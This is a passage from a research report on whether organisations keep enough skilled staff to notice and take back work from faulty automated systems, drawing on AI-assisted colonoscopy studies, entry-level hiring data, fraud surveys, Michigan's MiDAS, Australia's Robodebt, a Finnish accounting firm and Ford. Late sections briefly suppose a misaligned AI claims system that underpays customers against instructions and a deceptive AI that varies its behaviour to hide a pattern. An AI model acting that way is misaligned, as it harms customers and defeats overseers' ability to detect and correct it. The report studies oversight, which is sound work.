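In a much longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital for three years with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had been good at the start kept improving. But Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in equal numbers of patients.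 They suggested that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that unmeasured differences between patients were a likelier cause. If Henry and East are right, a clinic's detection rate could improve while its doctors missed more cancers.

The little evidence on trainees favours training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 unaided procedures of doctors trained with AI and doctors trained without it. The AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients and the other group in 30.3 per cent. Each group had only three doctors, so one gifted trainee could account for much of the gap.

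All these doctors still steered the camera and examined the bowel themselves, so the clinic results may understate the effect of full delegation. The results also give little support to precise forecasts. If changes in patients or pace of work caused part of the fall in Poland, the forgetting rate that Park and colleagues derived from it is too high.

### Fewer openings for beginners

An organisation also needs people to replace its experts when they retire. Catalini and colleagues predict that companies using AI will stop training these replacements, a problem they call the "missing junior loop". Several sets of labour data now provide evidence about this prediction.

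Payroll records provide some of the strongest evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from ADP, a large US payroll company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall. This comparison accounts for company-wide cuts, but not for companies that hired too many young programmers during the pandemic and later reduced their number.

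In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum compared firms instead of occupations, using résumés and job postings covering 62 million US workers. They classed a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. From 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, while senior employment did not fall. Early adopters may differ from the rest in other ways, including how much they expanded before 2023.

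Payroll data omit people who never get a job in the occupation. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, avoids this by grouping new graduates by college major. Among graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compares the job market for computer science graduates to that of a major recession. Graduates who take jobs in other sectors do not become programmers who could later check an AI system's code.

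Job postings show larger falls, but the comparisons are weaker. The share of entry-level jobs fell from 43 to 28 per cent in software and from 41 to 26 per cent in consulting, according to Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025). Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026) reports that entry-level postings in New York fell by about 37 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Hiring was unusually strong in 2022, which makes any later year look weak by comparison.

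The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, returned to the subject in November 2026 in a report with the organisation RAISE US. They found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

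That estimate depends on how well the old trend predicts what would otherwise have happened. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom hit technology and finance hard, and both began before most companies used generative AI. Not every missing hire is a beginner, although a hiring freeze hurts beginners most because they have no job to keep. A broader change may also be under way. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, described in ThePrint's *A college degree no longer helps you find a job faster*, found that young graduates now find work at roughly the same rate as young people with only a high school education.

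Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo, detected no effect on employment. They ranked 321 occupations by exposure, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, and found slower wage growth in the most exposed ones after 2023. But they measured whole occupations, so they could easily have missed a fall in the number of young workers. If workers under 26 make up a tenth of an occupation and their number falls by 13 per cent, total employment falls by only 1.3 per cent. The result is good evidence against mass replacement so far, but only weak evidence about beginners.

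Together, the data make it likely that employers are hiring fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI. It is still unclear how much of this decline is due to AI, and the cause affects how long it will last. A downturn would shrink a few cohorts of new staff, whereas a lasting change in how companies work would shrink every later cohort.

### Why the shortage comes late

A hiring freeze leaves experienced staff in place, so at first it does not reduce take-back capacity. Suppose the insurer with forty adjusters hires two a year, each stays for twenty years, and each takes five years to learn to work without help. While hiring continues, the office has ten beginners and thirty experienced adjusters. The insurer then stops hiring.

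| Years after hiring stops | Experienced adjusters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 |
| 10 (hiring resumes) | 20 |
| 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 |

For five years, beginners qualify as fast as veterans retire, so the number of experienced adjusters stays the same. The office may even seem stronger, because nobody spends time on teaching. If the insurer notices the decline in year ten and resumes hiring two people a year, the number keeps falling for another five years while the recruits train, and it does not return to thirty until year thirty.

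The insurer could shorten this period by hiring faster, if enough experienced staff remained to train the new hires, or by recruiting from competitors that had kept training people. Layoffs, by contrast, immediately reduce the company's capacity to take work back from the AI, and the company can see the reduction.

### Data that would reveal it

Total employment is a poor warning sign, because in the example it falls by a quarter before the insurer has fewer experienced staff. Counting staff by years of experience would give much earlier notice. An employer could use that count and the usual retirement age to work out how many qualified people it will have in ten years. Payroll companies could do the same for whole occupations. Where adjusters need a licence, regulators could compare the number of new licences with the number that lapse.

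Pay and vacancies give a later signal. If experts became scarce, their pay would rise relative to beginners' pay and their posts would stay open longer. The demand for senior adjusters that Rodriguez reports fits this pattern, but it would look the same if insurers had merely come to prefer experienced people.

Head counts can also exaggerate a shortage. If AI-assisted training works as well as the small Polish comparison of trainees suggests, an industry could manage with fewer beginners because a larger share of them would become skilled. To find out, employers would have to test each year's recruits without AI at the same point in their careers, for example after three years. Van de Sande and colleagues propose a similar approach for hospitals, which would track performance with and without AI separately. Norway's national endoscopy registry already records each doctor's results, so researchers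 could use it to compare doctors who trained before AI with those who trained after it.

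## Cases and records of who catches a faulty automated system

Counting experienced staff shows how many people could catch a faulty system, but not whether they would report it or whether anyone would listen. The largest body of evidence on how misconduct inside organisations is discovered concerns fraud by people. Detailed records also exist for two government systems, in Michigan and Australia, in which software began to make accusations that staff used to check.

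### How workplace fraud comes to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys examiners every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that the examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24 per cent of all the frauds, while automated monitoring of transactions exposed about 3 per cent.

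The share that depended on staff was more than 24 per cent, because people also carry out most of the routine checks. Internal audits, management reviews, document examinations and account reconciliations together exposed another 38 per cent.

However, the typical fraud exposed by a tip had already run for 12 months, compared with 7 months for one caught by automated monitoring. The gap may exist because monitoring catches the kinds of fraud that show up early in transaction data, so it doesn't prove that software would have found the same cases sooner than employees did. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud typically found it after 11 months, and those without one after 17. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that employees need somewhere to report a suspicion. Whistleblowers who bypassed the formal channels most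 often went to their direct supervisor, so an insurer that dismisses supervisors along with adjusters loses some of the people who would have received such reports.

Frauds also lasted longer when the perpetrator was more senior, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 months for managers and 23 months for owners or executives. Misconduct seems to last longer when the person responsible has authority over the people who might report it.

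These figures cover only frauds that someone discovered. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated, and it accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. If half of all frauds stay hidden, for example, employees' tips expose about 12 per cent of all frauds, rather than the 24 per cent found in the sample. The survey also omits employees who saw something and kept quiet. For both reasons, it can't be used to estimate the chance of noticing, which the three-factor formula for timely correction requires.

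### Dishonest employees and faulty software

Fraud by people is an imperfect guide to misbehavior by AI because colleagues can observe how a person behaves. ACFE reports that 84 per cent of fraudsters displayed at least one behavioral warning sign, such as refusing to take vacations or being unusually close to a vendor or customer. An AI system that settles claims does neither, so an adjuster would have to find the fault in its work.

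An AI system's work may also contain fewer clues that something is wrong. Fraudsters often have to tamper with records that somebody else created or can check; 39 per cent created false physical documents and 33 per cent altered real ones. An AI system that assesses the damage, writes the summary and issues the payment produces most of the record itself, so the record could be consistent throughout and still be wrong.

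Other differences make faulty software easier to catch than a dishonest employee. The employee may steal through one supplier for years, whereas a faulty system can mistreat thousands of people in the same way, and any of them can complain. Employees may also be more willing to report a machine than a colleague, although the manager who bought the machine can still retaliate. The fraud data give good reason to expect that employees are important for noticing AI faults, but we can't use them to predict how many faults employees would catch.

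### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million computer system, in late 2013. MiDAS decided who qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) quotes a state document that described the system as designed to run "without human intervention".

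The agency was under financial pressure to automate. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 per cent after the 2008 crisis, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). Its staff had also missed a great deal, and any comparison with the automated system should account for that. The state's auditor estimated that undetected fraud and uncollected overpayments had cost taxpayers $260 million (Michigan Public, 2011).

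From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, MiDAS made fraud findings without human backup, in cases dating as far back as 2007. According to Government Technology, the agency later acknowledged that the system had falsely accused about 20,000 people in that period. In some cases MiDAS approved benefits, paid them and then reversed its own approval, which made the payment look like fraud. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

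Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) puts MiDAS's error rate at 92 per cent because only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. This could overstate the problem, since innocent people are more likely to appeal than guilty ones. But in December 2016 the state published a review of cases decided by the computer, which didn't depend on who had appealed, and it found an error rate of 93 per cent, according to the Associated Press (2017).

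The pressure to correct MiDAS came largely from outside the agency. Reporters at FOX 17, a local television station, spent about a year covering people the system had wrongly accused. State auditors criticised the system in February 2016 and the agency's communication with claimants in April. After the review came out, Congressman Sander Levin demanded that the state re-examine every fraud finding from the period (Michigan Public, 2016).

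Claimants could easily notice the errors, since they knew whether they had lied, but the agency had made it hard for them to take the place of staff in catching them. According to Open Minds, the April audit found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time. An organisation that relies on customers to catch its errors has to tell them what it has decided and why, and give them a way to reach someone who can change the decision.

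The agency stopped the unreviewed findings first, saying in autumn 2015 that employees would start to double-check the system's conclusions. The state published the error rate a year later, and the victims waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according to the University of Michigan.

MiDAS was still in use eight years after the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency put people back into the process. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the agency called the technology antiquated and promised to replace it. Its formal reply to the auditors that month (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023) described "tremendous challenges" that the aging system had caused for its staff, employers and workers. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that auditors had also found errors in the other direction. The agency had set fraud penalties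 too low at least 49.4 per cent of the time and might have missed $840 million, partly because it had misprogrammed software on which it still relied extensively.

### Whether staff cuts delayed the correction

The agency also cut staff around the time of the launch, and some evidence suggests that these cuts contributed to the delay. In September 2014, almost a year after the launch, the contractor CSG reported that cases carried over from the old system made up 33 per cent of the agency's workload and that the backlog would continue. These cases were harder than ordinary ones, partly because their data had come from the old system. Employees with such a backlog had little time to investigate a suspicious fraud finding, so a larger staff might well have discovered the pattern earlier.

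But MiDAS was designed to issue fraud findings without requiring anyone's approval, so the agency could have kept every employee and still sent out the same accusations. It could also have made cuts elsewhere and kept a few people to check the findings.

The agency later reviewed about 28,000 other fraud findings in which people had played some part. Government Technology reports that these findings had a lower but still significant error rate, which suggests that employees prevented some mistakes. However, the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the difference in error rates does not measure what full human review would have achieved.

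More staff would have done little to shorten the longest delay, because by the time the state published the error rate, the fault was public knowledge and only compensation was still in dispute. The staff cuts accompanied the failure and may have prolonged it during the first 22 months, but nothing in this record shows that they caused the delay. A stronger test would need the number of fraud investigators before and after the launch, the number of cases each handled, and the dates on which any of them first raised doubts.

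### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme provides better evidence of what staff do when they see a fault, because a Royal Commission later collected their emails and testimony. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, used it to look for people who had been overpaid because they had under-reported their wages.

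The method's central flaw was that it relied on average income. Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they had actually earned in each fortnight, but employers had reported a total to the tax office for a longer period, often a whole year. The system divided that total evenly among the fortnights and treated the average as real income, according to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

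Suppose a woman works for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight and claiming no benefit. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The system averages her yearly income of $26,000 over all 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned $1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the system calculates that she should have received only $50 a fortnight. It multiplies the supposed overpayment of $450 by 13 and bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing. It may also add a 10 per cent penalty. The amounts are invented, but anybody with irregular work faced the same problem.

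The department had compared tax and welfare data before, but only to decide which files a person should examine. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to provide detailed payment records. They rarely used averaging, and when they did, it was usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady.

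Robodebt removed most of these steps. Its designers planned to work through 866,857 discrepancies and expected most recipients to deal with a website. Recipients now had to disprove the figure, sometimes with five-year-old payslips, even though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters. After the online system fully launched in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in how this version calculated debts and notified people of them.

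By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online process.

### The staff who objected

People inside the government recognised the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that such debts might be inconsistent with the law. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch that developed the idea, had reservations about proposing it without testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

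Frontline staff also recognised the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that the new process did not collect the information needed for a proper investigation. In early 2016 Taylor raised this with a supervisor and an internal help desk, then with more senior managers. A year later the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, assured all staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote back that Campbell was "being misled", according to The Canberra Times. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns or those of another whistleblower.

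Taylor could compare the new process with the investigation that a compliance officer was supposed to carry out. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, was used to receiving an explanation of each debt from the team that had raised it and noticed that the explanations had disappeared. Baker told the commission that the way the system arrived at debts seemed "bizarre or magical", according to Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. This supports Bainbridge's point that people judge a machine's work better when they know how to do that work themselves. A recruit who had only ever seen averaged debts might have thought them normal.

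Employees who raised such concerns were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended. Taren Preston, a former social worker at the department, recalled senior employees responding "so sad, too bad" (Bannister, *‘So sad, too bad’ response to robodebt impacts*). Johnson (2023) reported that some staff wrote anonymously to the commission, saying that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal.

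The employees who came forward are not a random sample, and the commission declined to assume their experience was universal. People also tend to remember their doubts more clearly after a scandal. But Taylor's emails, the 2014 comparison and the lawyers' advice all date from before or during the scheme, so hindsight cannot explain them.

### Why the scheme continued

The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. Officials were under intense pressure to deliver those savings. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them. Staff afterwards drafted a briefing for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from going further. The commission described a culture that discouraged people from passing on bad news.

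Officials also hid the legal problem from people who could have acted on it. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017, officials at first withheld the 2014 legal advice. They later handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman accepted in an April report that the system followed the law, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound.

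In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The first had intentionally misled officers of the other department in 2015, and the second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigation cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison. It found too little admissible evidence to establish a criminal offence by either official.

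Even when a challenge succeeded, the department limited its effect to one person. An administrative tribunal ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor applied the ruling to anyone else. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. An insurer with a misaligned claims system could do the same by raising its offer to every customer who complains. Its records would list these complaints as resolved, while the system went on underpaying everyone else.

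The department put people back into the process without correcting it. In February 2017 it introduced a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, and it suspended averaging for some reviews. It resumed averaging in August. The public service commissioner later found that Campbell knew or ought to have known at that time that the debts might be inaccurate (quoted in The New Daily, 2024). Over the next three financial years, between 52 and 66 per cent of the scheme's debt calculations still used averaging. The employees who carried out the manual step could handle a file but could not reject the method, so they were supervisors in name only.

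Some employees kept raising concerns. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at the Department of Social Services, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017 and asked for permission to seek outside legal advice. Managers refused until July 2018, when one of them agreed. Within weeks, the law firm Clayton Utz sent draft advice that the practice was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never asked for the final version, and the draft reached neither the minister nor the head of the department.

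Two court cases ended the scheme. Masterton's challenge led government lawyers to recommend asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. The Solicitor-General concluded in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The minister received the opinion five weeks later and announced on 19 November that the practice would end. In the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government accepted a court declaration that averaged income alone was not enough. The government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The scheme saved about $406 million but cost $971 million, a net loss of $565 million.

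Disciplinary findings followed in 2024, when the Australian Public Service Commission concluded that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times (Wong, 2024, *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*). Campbell's breaches included an inadequate response to whistleblower complaints.

### Noticing, acting and restoring

| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
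| Noticing | Accused claimants, reporters and state auditors drove the exposure | Lawyers and other officials raised problems before the launch, and frontline staff did so soon afterwards |
| Acting | The agency ended findings without human backup after 22 months | The government ended averaging nearly four years after Taylor's first warnings |
| Restoring | Employees resumed checking, but the agency kept the software for at least eight more years; victims waited nearly nine years for a settlement | The department hired temporary staff while the scheme ran; the government announced refunds in May 2020 |

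The records show employees noticing faults far more often in Robodebt than in MiDAS, yet Robodebt lasted longer. Two cases can't show that internal warnings are useless, especially since Australia's Cabinet supported Robodebt and a budget depended on it, whereas MiDAS belonged to a single state agency. The comparison does show that an organisation can miss most of its correction window even when skilled employees recognise a fault and repeatedly report it in writing. In terms of the three-factor formula, Robodebt's employees were almost certain to notice the fault, but the chance of action was close to zero.

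Firing the objectors would therefore have made little difference to when Robodebt ended, but Australians could have learned less about it afterwards. The Royal Commission relied on employees' emails and memories to establish who had known what. If software had handled the whole process from the start, the commission would have found far fewer people who could explain how the old reviews had worked and why the new debts looked wrong.

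The cases also differ in what it took to reverse the decisions. Michigan needed people to decide whether each accused person had committed fraud. Australia could cancel most of the debts as a group, because a debt based only on averaging had no legal basis, regardless of what the person had earned. In the meantime, the department had been forced to bring in large numbers of short-term and agency workers to answer questions because the website had failed, which offset part of the planned saving in labour. Neither government could undo all of the harm. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued for debts under the scheme.

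Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed that the welfare agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes and set up processes for managers to review and respond to their feedback. It also suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The second proposal deals more directly with what went wrong, because Taylor's managers had already received the feedback. The remedy that finally worked was a court case that the department could not quietly settle on its own terms. An insurer that wants its adjusters' warnings to matter could let them report to someone who is not responsible for the system's savings and who has the authority to suspend it.

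Both systems were rule-based software, and neither was a misaligned AI system. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission described Robodebt as "extremely rigid", since it followed the rules programmers had coded until people changed them. It calculated debts the way its designers had chosen. It had no goal of its own, and the people who ran it did the concealing. A deceptive AI system, or even one like the AI agents in recent incidents, could behave differently from case to case, which would make a pattern harder to find than the same faulty division in every file.

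Managers might act more quickly against a misaligned system than Australian officials did against Robodebt, because the system would be acting against their instructions and they would have no policy of their own to defend. They would have less reason to act quickly if the fault saved the organisation money, as low offers do for an insurer. An adjuster who reported low offers might get much the same answer as Taylor did.

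## Cases and surveys of organisations taking work back from machines

When managers act on a warning and switch a system off, somebody still has to do its work. Few organisations let outsiders watch this happen, because it exposes what their staff can't do. One accounting firm did, after it replaced a highly automated program with a plainer one and found that its accountants could no longer do part of their job. Ford has also said publicly that it relied too much on automated quality systems and had to hire experienced engineers.

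### What the accountants could no longer do

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, describe AccComp, their name for a bookkeeping firm with nearly 1,000 employees. The researchers arrived in November 2016 to ask about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that software had recently done for them.

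The task was fixed asset management, which means tracking how buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. It is unusually hard in Finland, where the firm is based, because a company may write off an asset at one pace in its accounts and at another in its tax return. For example, if it writes off €20,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts this year but only €15,000 for tax, somebody has to record the remaining €5,000 and carry it forward to a later tax year. If nobody does this for hundreds of assets, the two sets of figures diverge, and after a few years it is hard to find out why.

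In 2008 AccComp bought a conventional accounting program, which its supplier updated whenever the law changed. An accountant entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences, filled in the tax form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. AccComp used it for seven years, although *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the same firm, gives the period as more than a decade.

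In 2015 managers decided to run everything on one standard accounting system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and they often didn't know how to calculate or report depreciation. Worse, they didn't know some of the work existed. Nobody allocated the depreciation differences after the change, because the old program had always done so without anyone noticing. One accountant recalled that a "luxury feature" the firm had left out of the new package turned out to be the allocation function.

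The mistake surfaced some months later, when the tax agency and clients asked why balance sheets didn't match. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. AccComp had to call in consultants from the supplier whose program it had just abandoned, and they reconstructed the missing amounts in a spreadsheet. One accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions without the repair.

Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to learn. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported in 2018 that one of AccComp's accountants had never done the task without the program and so had no manual skill to lose. The program had interrupted skill formation as well as eroding existing skills, and AccComp could not tell the difference until it switched the program off.

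### Why nobody saw the loss

The program AccComp bought was right, so the accountants had no reason to doubt themselves. They had regularly answered queries from the tax office before the purchase, but afterwards these almost stopped. They began to submit the program's reports without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When officials did ask a question, one accountant copied the program's suggested answer. The program could display explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. One of them often stopped listening in training sessions on new tax rules, because the program's next update would handle the change.

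Managers saw correct reports and hours saved. Their one precaution had been to appoint an accountant as "key user" to attend outside courses and pass on what they taught. But the firm only encouraged the others to attend and never tested what they knew. The key user disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise.

The head of the unit, who knew fixed assets well, discovered the problem by asking an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the program's report. Any manager who understood the subject could easily have asked that question years earlier.

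The accountants were therefore badly placed to catch wrong figures while the program was running, though luckily for AccComp there were apparently few.

### How the feedback loops work

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a diagram of four feedback loops. The diagram starts with a tedious and difficult task, which people can make easier by practising it or by leaving it to software.

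| Loop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness | The task is a burden, so people work through it attentively. Their skill grows and the burden shrinks. |
| Reliance | The task is a burden, so people leave it to software. The burden shrinks at once. |
| Individual skill erosion | The software works well, so people stop paying attention. Their skill fades, the task would be harder to do by hand, and they rely on the software more. |
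| Organisational skill erosion | The software improves results, so managers stop enforcing training and checks. Staff pay less attention still. |

Software helps immediately, while practice takes time to help, so a busy accountant has a reason to choose the software every time. Each choice makes practice a little less attractive the next time. But in this model, people can rely heavily on a program for calculations without losing skill, as long as they still follow what it does, keep up with the rules and check the results. Managers can observe whether people have stopped doing these things more easily than they can measure skill.

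Accountants could have kept up their understanding by reading the program's explanations, but knowing the explanations were available made them more comfortable not reading them. An insurer that chooses an AI system because it explains its decisions should therefore count how often adjusters open the explanations.

The diagram has no numbers and cannot be used to predict how fast skill fades. It is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost the skill themselves. The interviewees were recalling earlier years, and nobody had tested them before 2008. Still, the mismatched balance sheets and the consultants' rescue are hard to attribute to faulty memory. They are also evidence from a working firm, which the short laboratory trials of unaided skill cannot provide.

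### How the firm recovered

The old program still displayed past records for long-standing clients. The accountants worked backwards from these records and from forms they had exported to Excel to find out how the program had calculated each figure. They studied its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. AccComp organised workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals so that the next person would not have to start from nothing.

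By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to change systems, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The period was unpleasant. One accountant who had mainly done general bookkeeping now spent most of the week on fixed assets. The staff had pleaded for the automation to come back, but managers refused because they thought the accountants should have the skill themselves. The firm later automated some of the repetitive steps again and tried to keep the knowledge spread across the team.

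This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument, in which lost skill can't be recovered. A firm that had delegated a task almost completely relearned it within a few years while continuing to serve clients. But conditions were favourable. The accountants still worked there, and the supplier was willing to help. Textbooks and courses on the subject were available, and the firm could correct the balance sheets afterwards.

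The old program was also reliable enough to learn from, which would not be true of a system that an organisation had switched off for misbehaving. If adjusters tried to relearn their job from the past decisions of a claims system that made low offers, they would learn to make low offers. They would instead need files that people had settled before the system was introduced, or colleagues who remembered how to value a damaged roof.

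### What Ford's executives said

In late June 2026, Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Charles Poon, vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly expected that giving AI its design requirements would produce good cars. It had also paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Over three years it had therefore hired 350 veteran engineers, many of them former employees and others from suppliers.

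Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* presents the company as bringing back the people it had replaced. So does OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary. But in their quoted remarks, the executives say only that Ford trusted automated tools too much and neglected its experts, not that it dismissed 350 engineers and gave their jobs to software.

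Reports also differ on how the experts left. CBT News paraphrases Poon as saying that Ford "let go" of experienced engineers before their knowledge could train the AI. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* uses the word "left", which could include retirement.

Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It’s Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) gives a more likely origin, a 2019 restructuring. *Ford to Cut 900 Jobs This Week, 7,000 by August* (Naughton, 2019) reported that the company would eliminate about a tenth of its white-collar jobs worldwide to save $600 million a year. The reasons given were the cost of keeping up with new technology and signs that demand for cars had peaked. Nobody at the time said that AI was replacing the workers.

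It isn't even clear how many of the 350 were rehired. Ford (2026) wrote in a press release that it had hired roughly 300 veteran engineers. In a later statement, which Rosenholtz quotes in full in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it had added more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". People promoted internally had never left, and the published accounts don't break the total down into promotions, new hires and returning employees.

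Ford seems to have lost much of its expertise to ordinary cost-cutting and then relied on automated tools that could not make up for it. The argument about delegation usually starts instead with AI taking over the work and staff leaving as a result. An organisation can therefore end up in the same position without deciding to replace anyone with AI, and its managers may not think of the problem as one of automation.

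Ford has kept its machines running rather than taking the work back as AccComp did. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, reports that the company now has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, where an AI vision system checks details such as hose and electrical connections. The veteran engineers it hired train younger colleagues, reprogram AI tools and run compulsory weekly design reviews. According to Carscoops, a specialist, Samuel Matt, and his team found during testing that part of the Explorer's manual tailgate closure didn't work. Ford has improved its chance of noticing faults while the machines are running, but this is little evidence of whether it could manage with them switched off.

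Ford describes these specialists as internal auditors who are free from daily production schedules, so they have time to look for trouble. A project team in a hurry can't skip their reviews, because the reviews are compulsory. The frontline staff who objected to Robodebt had neither that time nor a compulsory review.

### What the quality ranking can show

A day after the executives spoke, Ford came first among mass-market brands in an annual survey of new cars. JD Power (2026) counted the problems that owners had in the first 90 days, using answers from 78,514 buyers and lessees and repair data from dealers. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, and Nissan, in second place, had 156.

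Ford's problem count fell by 41 in a year, from 193 to 152, while the figure for the industry as a whole fell from 192 to 175. If Ford had only matched the industry's improvement, it would have ended at about 176, so roughly 24 of the 41 need an explanation specific to Ford. That is a large gain, and the veterans may well have contributed to it.

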